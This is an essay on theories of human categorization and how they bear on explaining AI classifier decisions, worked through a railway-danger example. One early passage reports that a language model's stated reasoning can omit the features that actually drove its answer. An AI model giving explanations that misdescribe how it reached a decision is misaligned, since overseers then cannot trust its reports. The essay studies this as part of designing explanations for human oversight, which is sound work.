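# Theories of human categorization and the explanation of AI decisions

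## Categories, explanations and the single-feature assumption

Categorization means treating different things as the same, such as calling two unlike objects chairs or two unlike scenes dangerous. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about what makes things belong to the same category, and psychologists have run experiments on the question for about a century. Computers now categorize things too, and people who rely on their decisions often want an explanation. Designers of these explanations have to assume something about what categories are like, and they often assume that one feature is enough to account for a decision.

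Suppose a camera beside a railway line photographs a trespasser, an AI system labels the scene "dangerous", and a safety officer asks why. Müller and Klausing (2026) used pictures of this kind in *When more precision is worse* to study how people judge a simulated AI. The person in each picture is either less than a metre from the rails or further away, facing the rails or facing away, and walking or doing something else, such as sitting or kneeling. The scenery behind the person has nothing to do with the danger. None of the three relevant features alone determines whether the scene is dangerous. A man close to the rails but walking away from them may be safer than one several metres off walking straight at them. "Person close to track" is easy to read as an explanation, but it leaves out much of what makes the scene dangerous.

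A classifier is a system that assigns inputs to categories. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, describes how a typical image classifier works. Its developers train it on pictures that people have already labelled, adjusting it to reduce its errors, and no one ever has to write down definitions of the categories. When the trained network receives a new picture, its middle layers extract features, its last layer gives each category a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The label is usually the most probable category. If there are only two categories, such as "dangerous" and "safe", someone has to choose how probable "dangerous" must be before the system raises an alarm. That choice depends partly on how bad a false alarm would be compared with a missed danger.

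A language model is a network that has learned from a large body of text to predict what comes next. It can act as a classifier, for example by judging whether a comment is abusive, and it can give a reason for its answer. But that reason is more text from the same network, and it may not accurately describe how the network reached its answer. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), a paper on delegating tasks to AI agents, cites work by Turpin and colleagues showing that a model's stated reasoning can omit the features that drove its answer.

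An explanation of a decision gives a person an account of why the system produced this output for this input. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) surveys earlier definitions and finds that they generally concern how an explanation is presented and neglect its source. In the railway example, a heatmap over the picture and a sentence underneath it may present the same information, but a fluent sentence may also present information that has little to do with the neural network.

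### Defining features, polythetic categories and graded ones

A defining feature is one that every member of a category has and no non-member has. Among polygons, having three sides is a defining feature of triangles. Many definitions need more than one condition. Smith and Medin (1981), in *The Classical View*, use the example of a square, which must be a closed figure, have four sides, have sides of equal length, and have equal angles. Each condition is necessary, since every square meets it, and the four are jointly sufficient, since anything that meets them all is a square. The classical theory holds that people represent categories in this way, and a category with this structure is called monothetic.

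Smith and Medin add that necessity is more than a perfect correlation. Even if no bachelor happened to wear a wedding band, going without one would not be part of what makes a man a bachelor. A classifier that learns from labelled examples can use only the correlations.

Members of a polythetic category share many features from a set, but each may lack some of them, and no feature is compulsory. For example, a railway might treat a scene as dangerous when at least three of these four things are true: the person is within a metre of the rails, faces them, is walking, and wears headphones. Five of the sixteen possible combinations count as dangerous, namely the one with all four features and the four with exactly one missing. Each feature is absent from one of these five, so none is necessary, and none is sufficient because the rule requires three. The boundary is still sharp, with no borderline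 combinations.

"Tall", by contrast, depends only on height once it is clear who is being compared with whom, but nobody can say exactly where tall begins. Égré illustrates this with a threshold that follows a bell curve centred on 180 cm, with a standard deviation of 5 cm. A man of 175 cm then has about a 16 per cent chance of counting as tall, a man of 180 cm a 50 per cent chance, and a man of 185 cm about an 84 per cent chance.

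A category is graded when things can belong to it more or less, as with "tall", or when some things are better examples of it than others. A category can be graded in one of these ways without the other. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, discusses the standard example that robins and penguins are both clearly birds, but most English speakers consider the robin more typical. Hampton thinks that one underlying scale of similarity can produce both kinds of gradation, and formal models of categorization make this idea exact. Even a category with a strict definition can have better and worse examples. Lupyan (2026), in *Categorization*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, reports that people rate a triangle with three unequal sides as less typical than an equilateral one. So differences in typicality do not prove, on their own, that a category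 lacks defining features.

Games seem to be both polythetic and graded. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein asked readers to look at board games, card games, ball games and others, and see whether they all have anything in common. Patience has no competition between players, and a child throwing a ball at a wall and catching it neither wins nor loses. Chess and tennis both take skill, but of very different kinds. He found a network of overlapping similarities, which he compared to the resemblances within a family, where build, eye colour, gait and temperament recur in different combinations. He also compared it to a thread, which is strong because many fibres overlap, even if none runs its whole length.

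Wittgenstein also thought the concept of a game had blurred edges. People can draw a boundary around games for a special purpose, but nobody needs one to use the word. Lupyan concludes that people impose a definition to suit their goals when they use a category, which is somewhat stronger than Wittgenstein's claim. Wittgenstein would explain "game" by describing some games and adding that these and similar things are called games. He did not regard this as a second-best method for people who cannot produce the definition.

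Smith and Medin deny that the argument about games refutes the classical theory. They point out that claiming games have no defining features amounts to claiming that nobody has found any yet, and one good proposal would overturn both claims. Perhaps people have looked for features they can perceive, while the defining features are abstract or functional. This is a fair point about human concepts, but it is not much help to someone designing an explanation, who cannot include a feature that nobody has discovered.

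### The single-feature assumption

A single-feature explanation accounts for a classification by one feature, rule or label. It is complete only if all inputs in the system's category share a feature that a person can recognize and check, and no other input has that feature. This single-feature assumption is stronger than the classical theory, which allows a definition to have several parts.

Without the restriction to features that a person can recognize and check, the assumption would be trivial, because all five dangerous combinations share the feature "has at least three of the four". Wittgenstein considered a similar suggestion, that games have in common the disjunction of all their common properties, and dismissed it as playing with words.

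The three-out-of-four rule shows how much can go wrong when the assumption is false. If the system reports "dangerous because the person is close to the rails", the officer concludes that closeness is the rule. But only four of the eight combinations in which the person is close are dangerous, and so is one of the eight in which the person is not. The officer will therefore predict 11 of the 16 correctly, the same number as somebody who heard no explanation and always answered "not dangerous". This calculation artificially treats all combinations as equally common. In real scenes features often occur together, and then a single feature can predict much better, at least until the system is used somewhere those features don't occur together.

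The officer could take the explanation to mean only that this scene would have received the other label if the person had stood further away. That can be true of a polythetic category. But when a scene has exactly three of the four features, removing any one of them changes the label, so three single-feature explanations are equally correct. When a scene has all four, removing any one leaves the label unchanged, so by this test no single feature explains the decision.

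Explanation methods depend on the single-feature assumption to different degrees. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) calls a concept important for a class if its presence is necessary for correct predictions of that class. A defining feature would also have to be sufficient. Heatmap methods give every region of an image a weight, so they can point to many features at once. But *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) argues that most of them implicitly assume a single map is enough for a person to understand the decision.

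### What "human-like" can mean

A demand for more human-like explanations can mean several things. One is that an explanation should match how people categorize. If people recognize danger by comparing a scene with others they remember, the system should show similar scenes. Another is that an explanation should match how people explain, which is a different activity. A person may take in distance, posture and movement at a glance and then say only "he was too close". *Explanation Strategies for Image Classification in Humans vs. Current Explainable AI* (Qi, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) found that people explored images more widely when explaining a classification than when making one. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Tim Miller, 2017) reviews a large literature on how people select and present explanations, and on the biases and social expectations involved.

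A designer may also mean that the explanation should help people understand the system, whatever form it takes. This can conflict with the other demands. "He was too close" sounds like something a colleague would say, but under the three-out-of-four rule it did not help the officer predict any better than a fixed guess. A table of all sixteen combinations does not resemble ordinary human thought or talk, but it would let the officer predict every case. Similar scenes may suit the way people categorize but still mislead them if they do not object when every scene has the same irrelevant background. Müller and Klausing tested this possibility in their railway experiment.

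Yang, Folke and Shafto propose in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) that people project their own beliefs onto an AI and interpret its explanation by comparing it with the one they would have given. If so, an explanation that resembles their own could strengthen a false belief about the system. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) cites a related warning by Herman that relying on human evaluations can lead researchers to create persuasive systems instead of transparent ones.

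Sorting tasks and typicality ratings can show how people categorize, and the reasons people give can show how they explain. Whether an explanation helps depends on what people can do once they have it.

### What oversight asks of an explanation

In high-risk uses of AI, helping people understand the system is partly a legal matter. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define such oversight as deliberate human activity to mitigate risks, in which people monitor a system and intervene when needed. They treat monitoring as a signal detection problem, in which the right cues have to be available and the overseer has to notice them and interpret them correctly.

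An explanation is one source of cues, but it cannot supply everything a human overseer needs. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists control and sustained motivation alongside understanding. For example, a safety officer who has no authority to stop a train gains little from knowing why the alarm went off.

A good explanation should help the officer predict what the system will do with new cases. To test this kind of prediction, Yang and colleagues showed people an image, with or without a heatmap, and asked which of two labels the AI would choose, such as "toaster" or "quill". The correct answer was the AI's label, even when the AI was wrong.

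The officer should also be able to spot a decision that rests on the wrong grounds, even when the decision is right. Müller and Klausing distinguish overfitting, in which a classifier uses irrelevant features in addition to the relevant ones, from shortcut learning, in which it uses them instead. If all the dangerous scenes in the training pictures come from one location, the classifier may learn to recognize the location. Classifiers have missed cows on a beach and reported sheep where there was only green grass. Test pictures from the same source as the training pictures will not expose the fault, because the shortcut works on them too. Some wrong grounds, such as a watermark on a medical image, are easy to show to a person. A background is harder to show, because the viewer may have to infer its influence from what several pictures have in common and then realize that the repetition is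 a bad sign.

Finally, the officer needs to know where the system is unreliable. In Égré's account of classifiers, doubt can arise when two categories have nearly equal scores, or when even the most probable category has a low probability and the picture may belong to no category the system has learned. The officer cannot detect either situation from the label alone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overseers see the confidence, drivers and limits of a decision when they decide. It also cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

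*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) separates judging reliability from predicting errors. Its evaluator is a language model playing someone with little training in statistics. In one task, it studies past forecasts with known errors and estimates the error of a new one. In another, it decides whether a forecast is reliable, partly by checking whether the inputs look unusual for the time of year. People can be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other. An officer may have learned that the alarm fails in fog without knowing why, while a colleague who knows that it responds to the scenery can predict its decisions quite well and has good reason not to trust them.

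## Formal theories of how people categorize

Psychologists usually distinguish a category, a set of things in the world, from a concept, whatever in a person's mind picks out that set. Wittgenstein's remarks on family resemblance concern categories and leave open what people store in memory and how they use it when they meet something new. Eleanor Rosch, the psychologist who made family resemblance a subject for experiments in the 1970s, was also careful not to commit herself on the structure of memory, as Medin and Rips report in *Concepts and Categories*. Several procedures could produce a family resemblance. Sanborn, Heller and colleagues (2021), in *REFRESH*, list prototype models, exemplar models and models with several prototypes per category.

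A theory of categorization has to include both a stored representation and a process for using it. Goldstone, Kersten and Carvalho, in *Categorization and Concepts*, give the example of a shadowy animal that might be a cat or a fox. Knowing what someone has stored about cats and foxes is not enough to predict what they will call it, because they might wait until the evidence for one animal passes a threshold, or they might compare the evidence for both and pick the stronger. Experiments can therefore support a representation only in combination with a process.

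The railway rule that requires three of four features is a test case. Four digits describe each scene, showing in order whether the person is close to the rails, facing them, walking, and wearing headphones, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A hypothetical trainee officer learns from ten labelled scenes.

- Category A (dangerous): 1111, 1110, 1101, 1011, 0111
- Category B (safe): 0000, 0001, 0010, 0100, 1000

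The training omits the six scenes with exactly two 1s. Each feature is present in four of the five A scenes and one of the five B scenes, so it is informative but not decisive. The theories differ on how the officer would classify 0111, a person some way off walking towards the rails with headphones on.

### Definitions, rules and exceptions

On the classical theory, the officer checks the scene against a list of conditions, rejecting it at the first failure and accepting it if every condition holds. No feature can go on the list for category A, because each is missing from at least one member. Combining features only makes the list stricter. Requiring "close and facing" excludes all the B scenes, but also two of the five A scenes.

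A looser rule, "at least two of close, facing and walking", sorts all ten scenes correctly without using the headphones. It is short and exact, but it is not a classical definition because none of the three features is necessary. So the absence of a defining feature does not rule out every theory based on rules.

Jerome Bruner and his colleagues proposed in 1956 that people find rules by forming and testing hypotheses. Someone who begins with simple hypotheses will soon try "close means dangerous", which classifies eight of the ten scenes correctly but wrongly puts 0111 in B and 1000 in A.

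A learner could give up the rule at this point or keep it and memorize the two mistakes. Nosofsky, Palmeri and McKinley (1994), in *Rule-Plus-Exception Model of Classification Learning*, argue that people form simple logical rules and remember occasional exceptions to them. Their model, RULEX, tries rules with one feature first, then combinations, and adds exceptions only if the rules still fall short. An officer who learns this way puts 0111 in B at first and later puts it in A, but only because this scene is on a short list of exceptions.

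Chance plays a part in RULEX, so two people who see the same scenes can learn different rules. Here four single-feature rules are equally good, and each has its own two exceptions. If four officers each adopt a different rule and never learn the exceptions, three of them will call 0111 dangerous and all four will call 1111 dangerous. An experimenter who averages their answers gets 75 per cent and 100 per cent, which looks like a graded category even though every officer is using an all-or-none rule.

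Some newer rule models put the same averaging inside one person, who is unsure which rule is right and gives weight to several. This makes rules compatible with graded judgements. However, Goldstone and colleagues note that people often find it very hard to learn a rule that holds only most of the time, especially if the rule concerns relations between parts.

### Prototypes

In psychology, a prototype is a summary of a category's characteristic features. Murphy (2002), in the "Theories" chapter of *The Big Book of Concepts*, complains that many writers treat it as a single best example, such as an ideal dog. Rosch explicitly denied holding this view. It is hard to imagine one ideal bird that could represent penguins, parrots and hummingbirds, and a single example doesn't show how much a category's members vary. A list of weighted features can show this variation. For dogs, it might give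 "short hair" a high weight, "long hair" a lower one and "hairless" a very low one.

To classify an animal, a person adds up the weights of the listed features it has, subtracts for features that do not fit, and compares the total with a criterion. An animal that eats meat, wears a collar and lives as a pet has three features of dogs, but if it has neither the shape nor the bark, its total stays below the criterion. Borderline cases have totals near the criterion, so a slight change in one weight can reverse the answer.

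With two competing categories, a person can compare an item with both prototypes. The most common value of every feature in category A is 1, so its prototype is 1111. The prototype of B is 0000. The scene 0111 differs from A's prototype in one feature and from B's in three, so it belongs in A.

*Context Theory of Classification Learning* (Medin and Schaffer, 1978) shows that this comparison amounts to a sum. Each feature adds its weight if its value is typical of A and subtracts it if the value is typical of B. If all the weights are 1, the total for 0111 is −1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 2, and the total for 1111 is 4. Both totals are positive, so both scenes go in A, and 1111 is the better example.

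The weights can differ. If closeness has a weight of 4 and the other features keep a weight of 1, the total for 0111 is −4 + 3 = −1, and the scene goes in B. Whenever closeness outweighs the other three features combined, it decides every case, so the officer sorts exactly like someone with a single-feature rule, despite still having a complete prototype in mind.

A weighted sum is limited because it treats each feature separately. Perhaps people also notice which features go together, such as white fur and living in the Arctic. But Murphy calculates that someone who knows 25 things about bears would have to keep track of 300 pairs and 2,300 triples. A schema instead sorts features into slots and records how they are related. It can specify that a bird's head is black or green but not both, and that its eyes are above its beak. An unstructured list of features leaves out these relations.

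### Exemplars

In exemplar theories, a person's concept of a dog consists of the individual dogs they remember, not a summary of them. The person classifies a new animal as a dog if it is similar enough to those dogs and not too similar to goats or wolves they remember.

In Medin and Schaffer's version, the new item cues the memory of similar items. Two identical items have a similarity of 1. Each feature on which they differ multiplies the similarity by a number between 0 and 1, which is smaller when the difference is more noticeable. If that number is 0.3 for every feature, one mismatch leaves a similarity of 0.3 and two leave 0.09. The probability of answering A is the new item's total similarity to the stored A items, divided by its total similarity to all stored items.

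The officer has already seen 0111, so it matches the officer's memory of it exactly and contributes 1. It differs from 1111 in one feature, which adds 0.3, and from the other three A scenes in two features each, which together add 0.27. The total for A is 1.57. For the other category, 0000 contributes 0.027, the scenes 0001, 0010 and 0100 together contribute 0.27, and 1000 contributes 0.0081, for a total of 0.3051. The probability of A is therefore 1.57 / 1.8751, or about 0.84. The same calculation for 1111 gives about 0.95.

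So the prototype gets the more confident answer, although no prototype is stored. The effect remains if the officer never sees the prototypes, 1111 and 0000, in training. The probability of A is then about 0.92 for 1111, which is new, and about 0.82 for 0111, which is familiar. The new scene has four close neighbours in A, whereas the familiar one has only its own memory and three more distant ones. Someone who classifies an unseen prototype well has therefore not necessarily worked out a summary of the category. *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* also applies a summed-similarity rule to typicality judgements. With all ten scenes in memory, the total similarity to category A is 2.2 for 1111 and 1.57 for 0111, so 1111 should seem more typical.

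When similarities are multiplied rather than added, a mismatch on one very important feature can bring the overall similarity close to zero. A mannequin resembles a human being in many respects, but people don't categorize it as one. Multiplication can explain this if being alive is a very important feature. Medin and Schaffer point out that a feature can therefore act as if it were necessary even when people have no definition of the category.

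Multiplication also favours a few close matches over many moderate ones. One neighbour with a single mismatch and another with three give a total similarity of 0.327, while two neighbours with two mismatches each give only 0.18. Exemplar and prototype models can therefore make different predictions. Medin and Schaffer use a smaller set in which A contains 1111, 1110 and 0001, and B contains 0000, 0011 and 1100. The prototypes are again 1111 and 0000. A new item, 0101, differs from each prototype in two features, so a prototype model with equal weights predicts an even split. The exemplar model, with 0.3 per mismatch, predicts A 61 per cent of the time, mainly because 0101 differs from 0001 in only one feature.

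Robert Nosofsky's generalized context model extends the theory to features that vary by degree, such as size. It has three steps. The first formula gives the distance between two items x and y, the second turns distance into similarity, and the third gives the probability of choosing A:

d(x, y) = (Σ wₖ · |xₖ − yₖ|ʳ)^(1/r)

s(x, y) = e^(−c · d(x, y))

P(A given x) = S(x, A) / (S(x, A) + S(x, B))

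Here wₖ is the attention a person gives to feature k, and the attention weights add up to 1. S(x, A) is the sum of the similarities between x and every stored member of A. The sensitivity c determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. The exponent r is usually 1 for features that people can easily attend to one at a time, such as size and colour, and 2 for features that blend in perception, such as hue and saturation.

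When r is 1, distances on separate features add up, so the similarities multiply, which makes Medin and Schaffer's rule a special case. Setting all four weights to 0.25 and c to about 4.8 gives the similarity of 0.3 per mismatch used above.

The formulas need a position for every item on every feature. For simple digits, these positions are obvious. For natural objects, researchers often ask people how similar the objects are, then use a statistical method called multidimensional scaling to find positions that reproduce the answers. Goldstone and colleagues object that this method leaves out how a person arrives at these positions.

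It is also implausible that people keep a separate memory of every dog they have seen. They may store only some of the dogs, or only parts of them, or merge two similar chihuahuas into one memory. Models that merge items in this way lie between exemplar and prototype models. In John Anderson's rational model of categorization, each new item joins an existing cluster or starts a new one. Before taking the item's features into account, the model assigns a probability of M / (n − 1 + α) to a cluster with M members and α / (n − 1 + α) to a new cluster, where n − 1 is the number of items seen so far. If α is 1, the tenth railway scene has a 50 per cent chance of joining a cluster of five and a 10 per cent chance of starting its own. The model then adjusts these probabilities for how well the features fit. It becomes a prototype model if each category has a single cluster, and an exemplar model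 if every item has its own.

### How exemplars can imitate a single-feature rule

Suppose the officer has stored all ten scenes but now attends only to closeness. Differences in the other features no longer count, and a difference in closeness still reduces similarity to 0.3. The scene 0111 now has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0.3 to each of the other A scenes, for a total of 2.2. Among the B scenes, the four in which the person is also far away contribute 1 each and 1000 contributes 0.3, for a total of 4.3. The probability of A falls from 0.84 to 2.2 / 6.5, about 0.34.

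Every scene with a distant person now gets 0.34 and every scene with a close one gets 0.66. The generalized context model widens the gap to about 0.20 and 0.80, because its attention weights have a fixed total, so moving all the attention to closeness also makes differences in closeness more noticeable. Many versions also raise both similarity totals to a power, which represents how consistently a person picks the more likely answer. With a power of 3, the officer calls 0111 dangerous less than 2 per cent of the time, despite having seen that scene with the correct label.

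Someone who sorts by one feature may therefore be using a single-feature rule, a prototype that weights that feature much more than the others, or memories of complete examples with attention focused almost entirely on that feature. Nosofsky and Johansen use this flexibility to defend exemplar theories. They argue that similarity depends on context, because people shift their attention and become more or less sensitive to differences. Averaging can also make rule-based answers look as if they came from similarity, as it did for the four officers with different rules.

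A model flexible enough to imitate a rule can still help explain how people categorize, because a researcher cannot choose new weights for each item. The same few numbers have to account for every answer given in the same conditions. Murphy notes that the number fitted for a mismatch combines how different the values look with how much attention people pay to them, and that the fitting procedure cannot separate the two. However, eye movements can provide an independent estimate of where people's attention went.

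The hidden difference can matter later, for example if the railway tells the officer that closeness matters less than they thought. An officer who has stored complete scenes can attend to the other features and reclassify everything, while one who has stored only "close means dangerous" has to start again. But Medin and Schaffer note that someone testing a hypothesis about colour may store little about shape. Similarly, an officer who ignored the headphones during training may have no memory of them to use.

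### Causal knowledge

All these procedures ignore what the four digits mean. They would work the same way if the digits stood for wearing a hat, carrying an umbrella, having a beard and being left-handed. Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin objected to this in 1985. In their best-known example, a man jumps into a swimming pool fully clothed, and onlookers conclude that he is drunk. Jumping into pools fully clothed is probably not part of anyone's concept of a drunk person. People draw the conclusion because drunkenness would explain what he did.

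On this theory-based view, people use what they know about causes to decide which features matter and how they are related. These "theories" can be fairly simple. Goldstone and colleagues describe work by Susan Carey in which children judged that a toy monkey is more like a human than a worm is. But when the children learned that humans have spleens, they thought the worm was more likely than the toy monkey to have one too. Lance Rips asked adults about a bird that toxic waste had changed into something resembling an insect. They judged it more similar to an insect but still considered it a bird.

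On the theory-based view, the officer cannot classify 0111 without knowing what the digits mean. With their meanings known, the scene is easy to classify as dangerous, because the person, though still some distance from the rails, is heading for them and may not hear a train. The headphones matter because they block sound, and they would matter much less if the person were walking in the opposite direction. If the digits stood for hats and umbrellas, the same background knowledge would give the officer a reason to wonder whether the labels were right.

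No general formula follows from this, because the modeller has to specify the relevant knowledge each time. Researchers have instead added knowledge to existing models. Evan Heit's version of the exemplar model stores real examples along with imagined ones that fit what the person already believes. If the officer imagines one more scene of type 0111 and stores it in A, the probability of A rises from 0.84 to about 0.89. Other models start with stronger connections between features and categories where a theory would predict a link.

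Similarity still has a role in the theory-based view, as Murphy and Medin always thought it would. Rips asked people to imagine a round object three inches across. They tended to judge it more similar to a quarter than to a pizza, but more likely to be a pizza, since quarters cannot be that large. When Smith and Sloman repeated the experiment with a fuller description of the object, people tended to choose the quarter on both questions. How much people rely on knowledge or similarity evidently depends on what other information they have.

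Besides causal knowledge, experience with many categories may explain which features count. Sanborn and colleagues criticize most models for taking separate features such as size and colour for granted. Their model, REFRESH, begins with similarity alone and no preferred features, and learns from many categories how their members tend to vary. Members of natural categories often vary along the dimensions that people treat as separate features, such as shape and colour. After experience with such categories, the model develops a human-like preference for sorting by these features. People might therefore learn their preference for single features by comparing examples.

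### Hybrids and pluralism

If people sometimes use rules and sometimes similarity, a model can include both. ATRIUM and COVIS each have one part that uses rules and another that uses similarity, and COVIS assigns them to different brain regions. If the rule part gives 0111 a probability of 0 of being dangerous and the exemplar part gives it 0.84, weighting them equally gives 0.42. The hard part of building any hybrid is specifying what determines the weights, because a modeller who could choose them freely for each scene could fit almost any answer.

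*Heterogeneous Proxytypes Extended* (Lieto, 2019) describes a computer system with an explicit procedure for choosing which stored representation to use when categorizing an item. Its concept of a dog includes a prototype, individual dogs such as Lassie, and facts that hold for all dogs, such as that they are animals. If a new item is close enough to a stored individual, the system uses that individual. Otherwise it uses whichever prototype or individual is closest. Lieto proposes that a check against background knowledge should also be able to overrule a prototype, as when someone has made a dog look like a raccoon. Checking individuals first is sensible because some items, such as penguins, match their category's prototype poorly but are easy to recognize for anyone who has seen one before.

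In *Doing without Concepts* (2009), the philosopher Edouard Machery argues more radically that psychologists should drop the word "concept" and study prototypes, exemplars and theories separately. In his view, people have all three for the same category and use them in different mental processes. He thinks the three have so little in common that what is true of one will rarely hold for the others just because they are all called "concepts".

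Daniel Weiskopf, another philosopher, accepts this variety but keeps the word "concept". He argues that concepts can belong together because of what they do, such as letting people think about dogs and combine that thought with others, even if they are built in different ways. Lieto's system gives some idea of how this could work, since it ties all its representations of dogs to the same entry. Goldstone and colleagues suspect that psychologists treat "concept" as more rule-like than it is. If they are right, the lack of a common structure is not a reason to give up the word, just as it is not a reason to give up "game".

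Another reply is that the variety may be partly an illusion. One exemplar model with adjustable attention can behave like a rule, and one cluster model can become either a prototype or an exemplar model, so different behaviour does not require different kinds of representation. This is a good reason not to infer a separate representation from every new pattern of results, but it does not show that there is only one kind. Goldstone and colleagues conclude that people have several strategies and choose among them according to the categories they are learning.

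### What an explanation would contain on each theory

The theories differ in what a designer would need to tell a person. Suppose the officer, or a system that works the same way, has classified 0111 as dangerous.

| Theory | What a faithful explanation of the decision contains |
|---|---|
| Classical definition | The conditions that every dangerous scene meets, each checked against this one. For these ten scenes there are none. |
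| Rule plus exceptions | The rule that close means dangerous, and the fact that this scene is a memorized exception to it. |
| Prototype | All four features with their weights: facing, walking and headphones for "dangerous", distance against. |
| Exemplar | The remembered scenes that counted most, with their labels, and the attention paid to each feature. |
| Theory-based | The causal story: the person is approaching the rails and may not hear a train. |

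"Walking towards the rails" might be part of several of these explanations, but it is not the whole of any of them. One feature is enough to explain the decision only if the officer uses a single-feature rule, or if the weights or attention are so uneven that the other features make no difference. If that feature is facing, walking or headphones, naming it accurately explains why the officer called 0111 dangerous. If it is closeness, the officer would normally have called the scene safe, and "the person was far from the rails" would have accurately explained that wrong answer.

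The exemplar explanation is the easiest to shorten. About 53 per cent of the total similarity for 0111 comes from the officer's memory of that scene, and about 16 per cent comes from safe scenes. Showing only the closest dangerous scenes would hide the evidence that 0111 is safe.

Leaving out attention can be worse. When the officer attends only to closeness and calls 0111 safe, the safe scenes that count most are 0000, 0001, 0010 and 0100. The person is far from the rails in all four, but each of the other features is also absent from three of them. Someone who saw these scenes without being told that the officer attended only to closeness could reasonably conclude that the officer had counted the signs of danger and found too few.

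## What explanation methods assume about categories

Designers of explanation methods rarely commit to a theory of categories, but the form of an explanation usually implies one. Reporting a short rule makes sense if short rules fit the category. Scoring each feature treats the decision as a sum, as prototype theory does, while showing similar cases treats it as a comparison with remembered examples.

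Suppose the railway installs an AI system that counts the four signs of danger and raises the alarm when at least three are present. It labels all ten training scenes correctly, although the dangerous scenes have only a family resemblance. A designer who wants a one-line explanation anyway might choose "the person is close to the rails", which means that the first digit is 1. This rule agrees with the system on 8 of the 10 scenes, namely the four dangerous scenes in which the person is close and the four safe scenes in which the person is further away. Always answering "dangerous" would agree on 5. The rule misses the danger in 0111 and raises a false alarm for 1000.

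Researchers often call this rate of agreement the fidelity of an explanation, and here it is 80 per cent. In the eight scenes where the rule works, most of the other features point the same way as closeness, but in the two where it fails, all three point the opposite way. An officer would most want to know what the system will do when closeness conflicts with everything else, and the rule gets those scenes wrong.

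### Genus and differentia

Many dictionary definitions begin with a broader category, the genus, and add what distinguishes the thing from the rest of that category, the differentia. The method goes back to Aristotle. A triangle is a plane figure with three straight sides, and a quadrilateral is a plane figure with four. Giunchiglia, Erculiani and Passerini (2021) want machines to organize what they see in the same way, so that the machines can describe it in their users' words. *Egocentric Hierarchical Visual Semantics* (Erculiani, Bontempelli and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a guitar. The machine should first recognize a musical instrument, then detect that it has strings, and then that it has six.

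Taken literally, this is the classical theory, and it has that theory's usual problem, because a twelve-string guitar does not meet the definition.

Giunchiglia and colleagues do not think people recognize things by consulting definitions. In their example, someone sees two people approaching and eventually recognizes two friends, Karl by his white hair and Frank by his black hair and moustache. Knowing that a man is "an adult male person" would not have helped. Most people would also struggle to tell daisies apart using definitions that mention botanical families and native regions. The researchers therefore let the machine learn from visual input, and they use the user's answers to arrange what it has learned into a hierarchy that matches the user's words.

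In the version by Erculiani and colleagues, the program watches a short video of an object turning and groups similar neighbouring frames into views. To place a new object, it starts at the top of its hierarchy and moves down to the most probable branch, stopping when no branch is probable enough. It calculates each branch's probability from the stored view in that branch that is closest to the new view. When it stops, it asks the user whether it has found the right genus. If not, it moves back up, and further questions settle where the object belongs.

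The program has the form of a definition, but it works much like an exemplar model. Two objects share a genus if at least one view of the first resembles a view of the second. The members of a genus need not all share a view, so they could be linked only by overlapping resemblances, like the fibres in Wittgenstein's thread. The differentia is a pair of views that distinguishes two objects, such as views showing different tape on their backs. It need not be a property of every member of a category.

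Erculiani and colleagues tested the program on 405 videos of 81 objects arranged in a regular four-level hierarchy. The program's first guesses were closer to the correct position than the top of the hierarchy was, and they began to improve after about 60 videos. Another program stood in for the user and answered every question from the researchers' hierarchy. The test shows that the program can learn a regular hierarchy, but real users' categories may not form one.

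### Short rules

Objections to definitional thinking in AI are about as old as the commercial use of expert systems. In *Machine Learning, Clustering and Polymorphy*, a paper from the mid-1980s, Hanson (2013) criticized researchers for assuming that categories need lists of necessary and sufficient features, and that this assumption fits the evidence about people. He preferred rules that require a certain number of features from a larger set, like the railway's three out of four. His program for forming such categories was called WITT, after Wittgenstein.

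Hanson also asked whether people find definitional categories easier to understand, as their supporters had claimed. An existing program had divided ten toy trains into two groups, one described by a short car and a closed top, and the other by either two cars or a car with a jagged top. Hanson asked 13 people to sort the trains into two piles in five different ways, and none of them produced the program's groups. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because there are 511 ways to divide ten trains into two piles. The stronger evidence is that when people saw which group each train belonged to, only one of them, a computer scientist, came close to stating the rule.

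Anchors is a more recent method that produces short rules. *Understanding via exemplification in XAI* (Mann, 2024) describes an anchor as a set of one or more feature values that makes a particular classification highly probable. To find one, the software keeps some features of an input fixed, varies the others, and checks how often the system's answer stays the same. If the answer changes too often, the software fixes another feature and repeats the test.

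An anchor has to be sufficient, or nearly so, but not necessary, so one category can have several anchors. Anchors therefore suit polythetic categories better than a definition would. Among the ten railway scenes, "close and facing the rails" is a perfect anchor, because all three scenes that fit it are dangerous. "Walking and wearing headphones" is another, and together the two anchors cover all five dangerous scenes.

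But the system would not raise the alarm for 1100, a person who is close to the rails and facing them but neither walking nor wearing headphones. The ten training scenes do not include this combination. If the software tries all sixteen combinations, "close and facing" is right for only three of the four it covers. A perfect anchor now needs three features, and covering the whole category takes four such anchors. The rule that the officer sees therefore depends on which variations the software tries.

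For images, the anchor is usually a patch of the picture, and Mann points out that people often cannot tell how closely a new picture has to match it. For example, a patch containing a pair of legs might represent walking, trousers or a position in the frame.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "if the person had been standing still, there would have been no alarm". The software searches for the smallest such change, and many versions are designed to favor changing as few features as possible. This search requires no assumptions about the category as a whole, because it only looks for a nearby point on the other side of the decision boundary.

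The single-feature assumption comes from the preference for few changes. For a scene with exactly three signs, such as 0111, three single changes are equally good, and the software may report just one. For 1111, it has to remove two signs, and six pairs are equally good. An officer who sees one pair could easily conclude that those two features matter more than the others.

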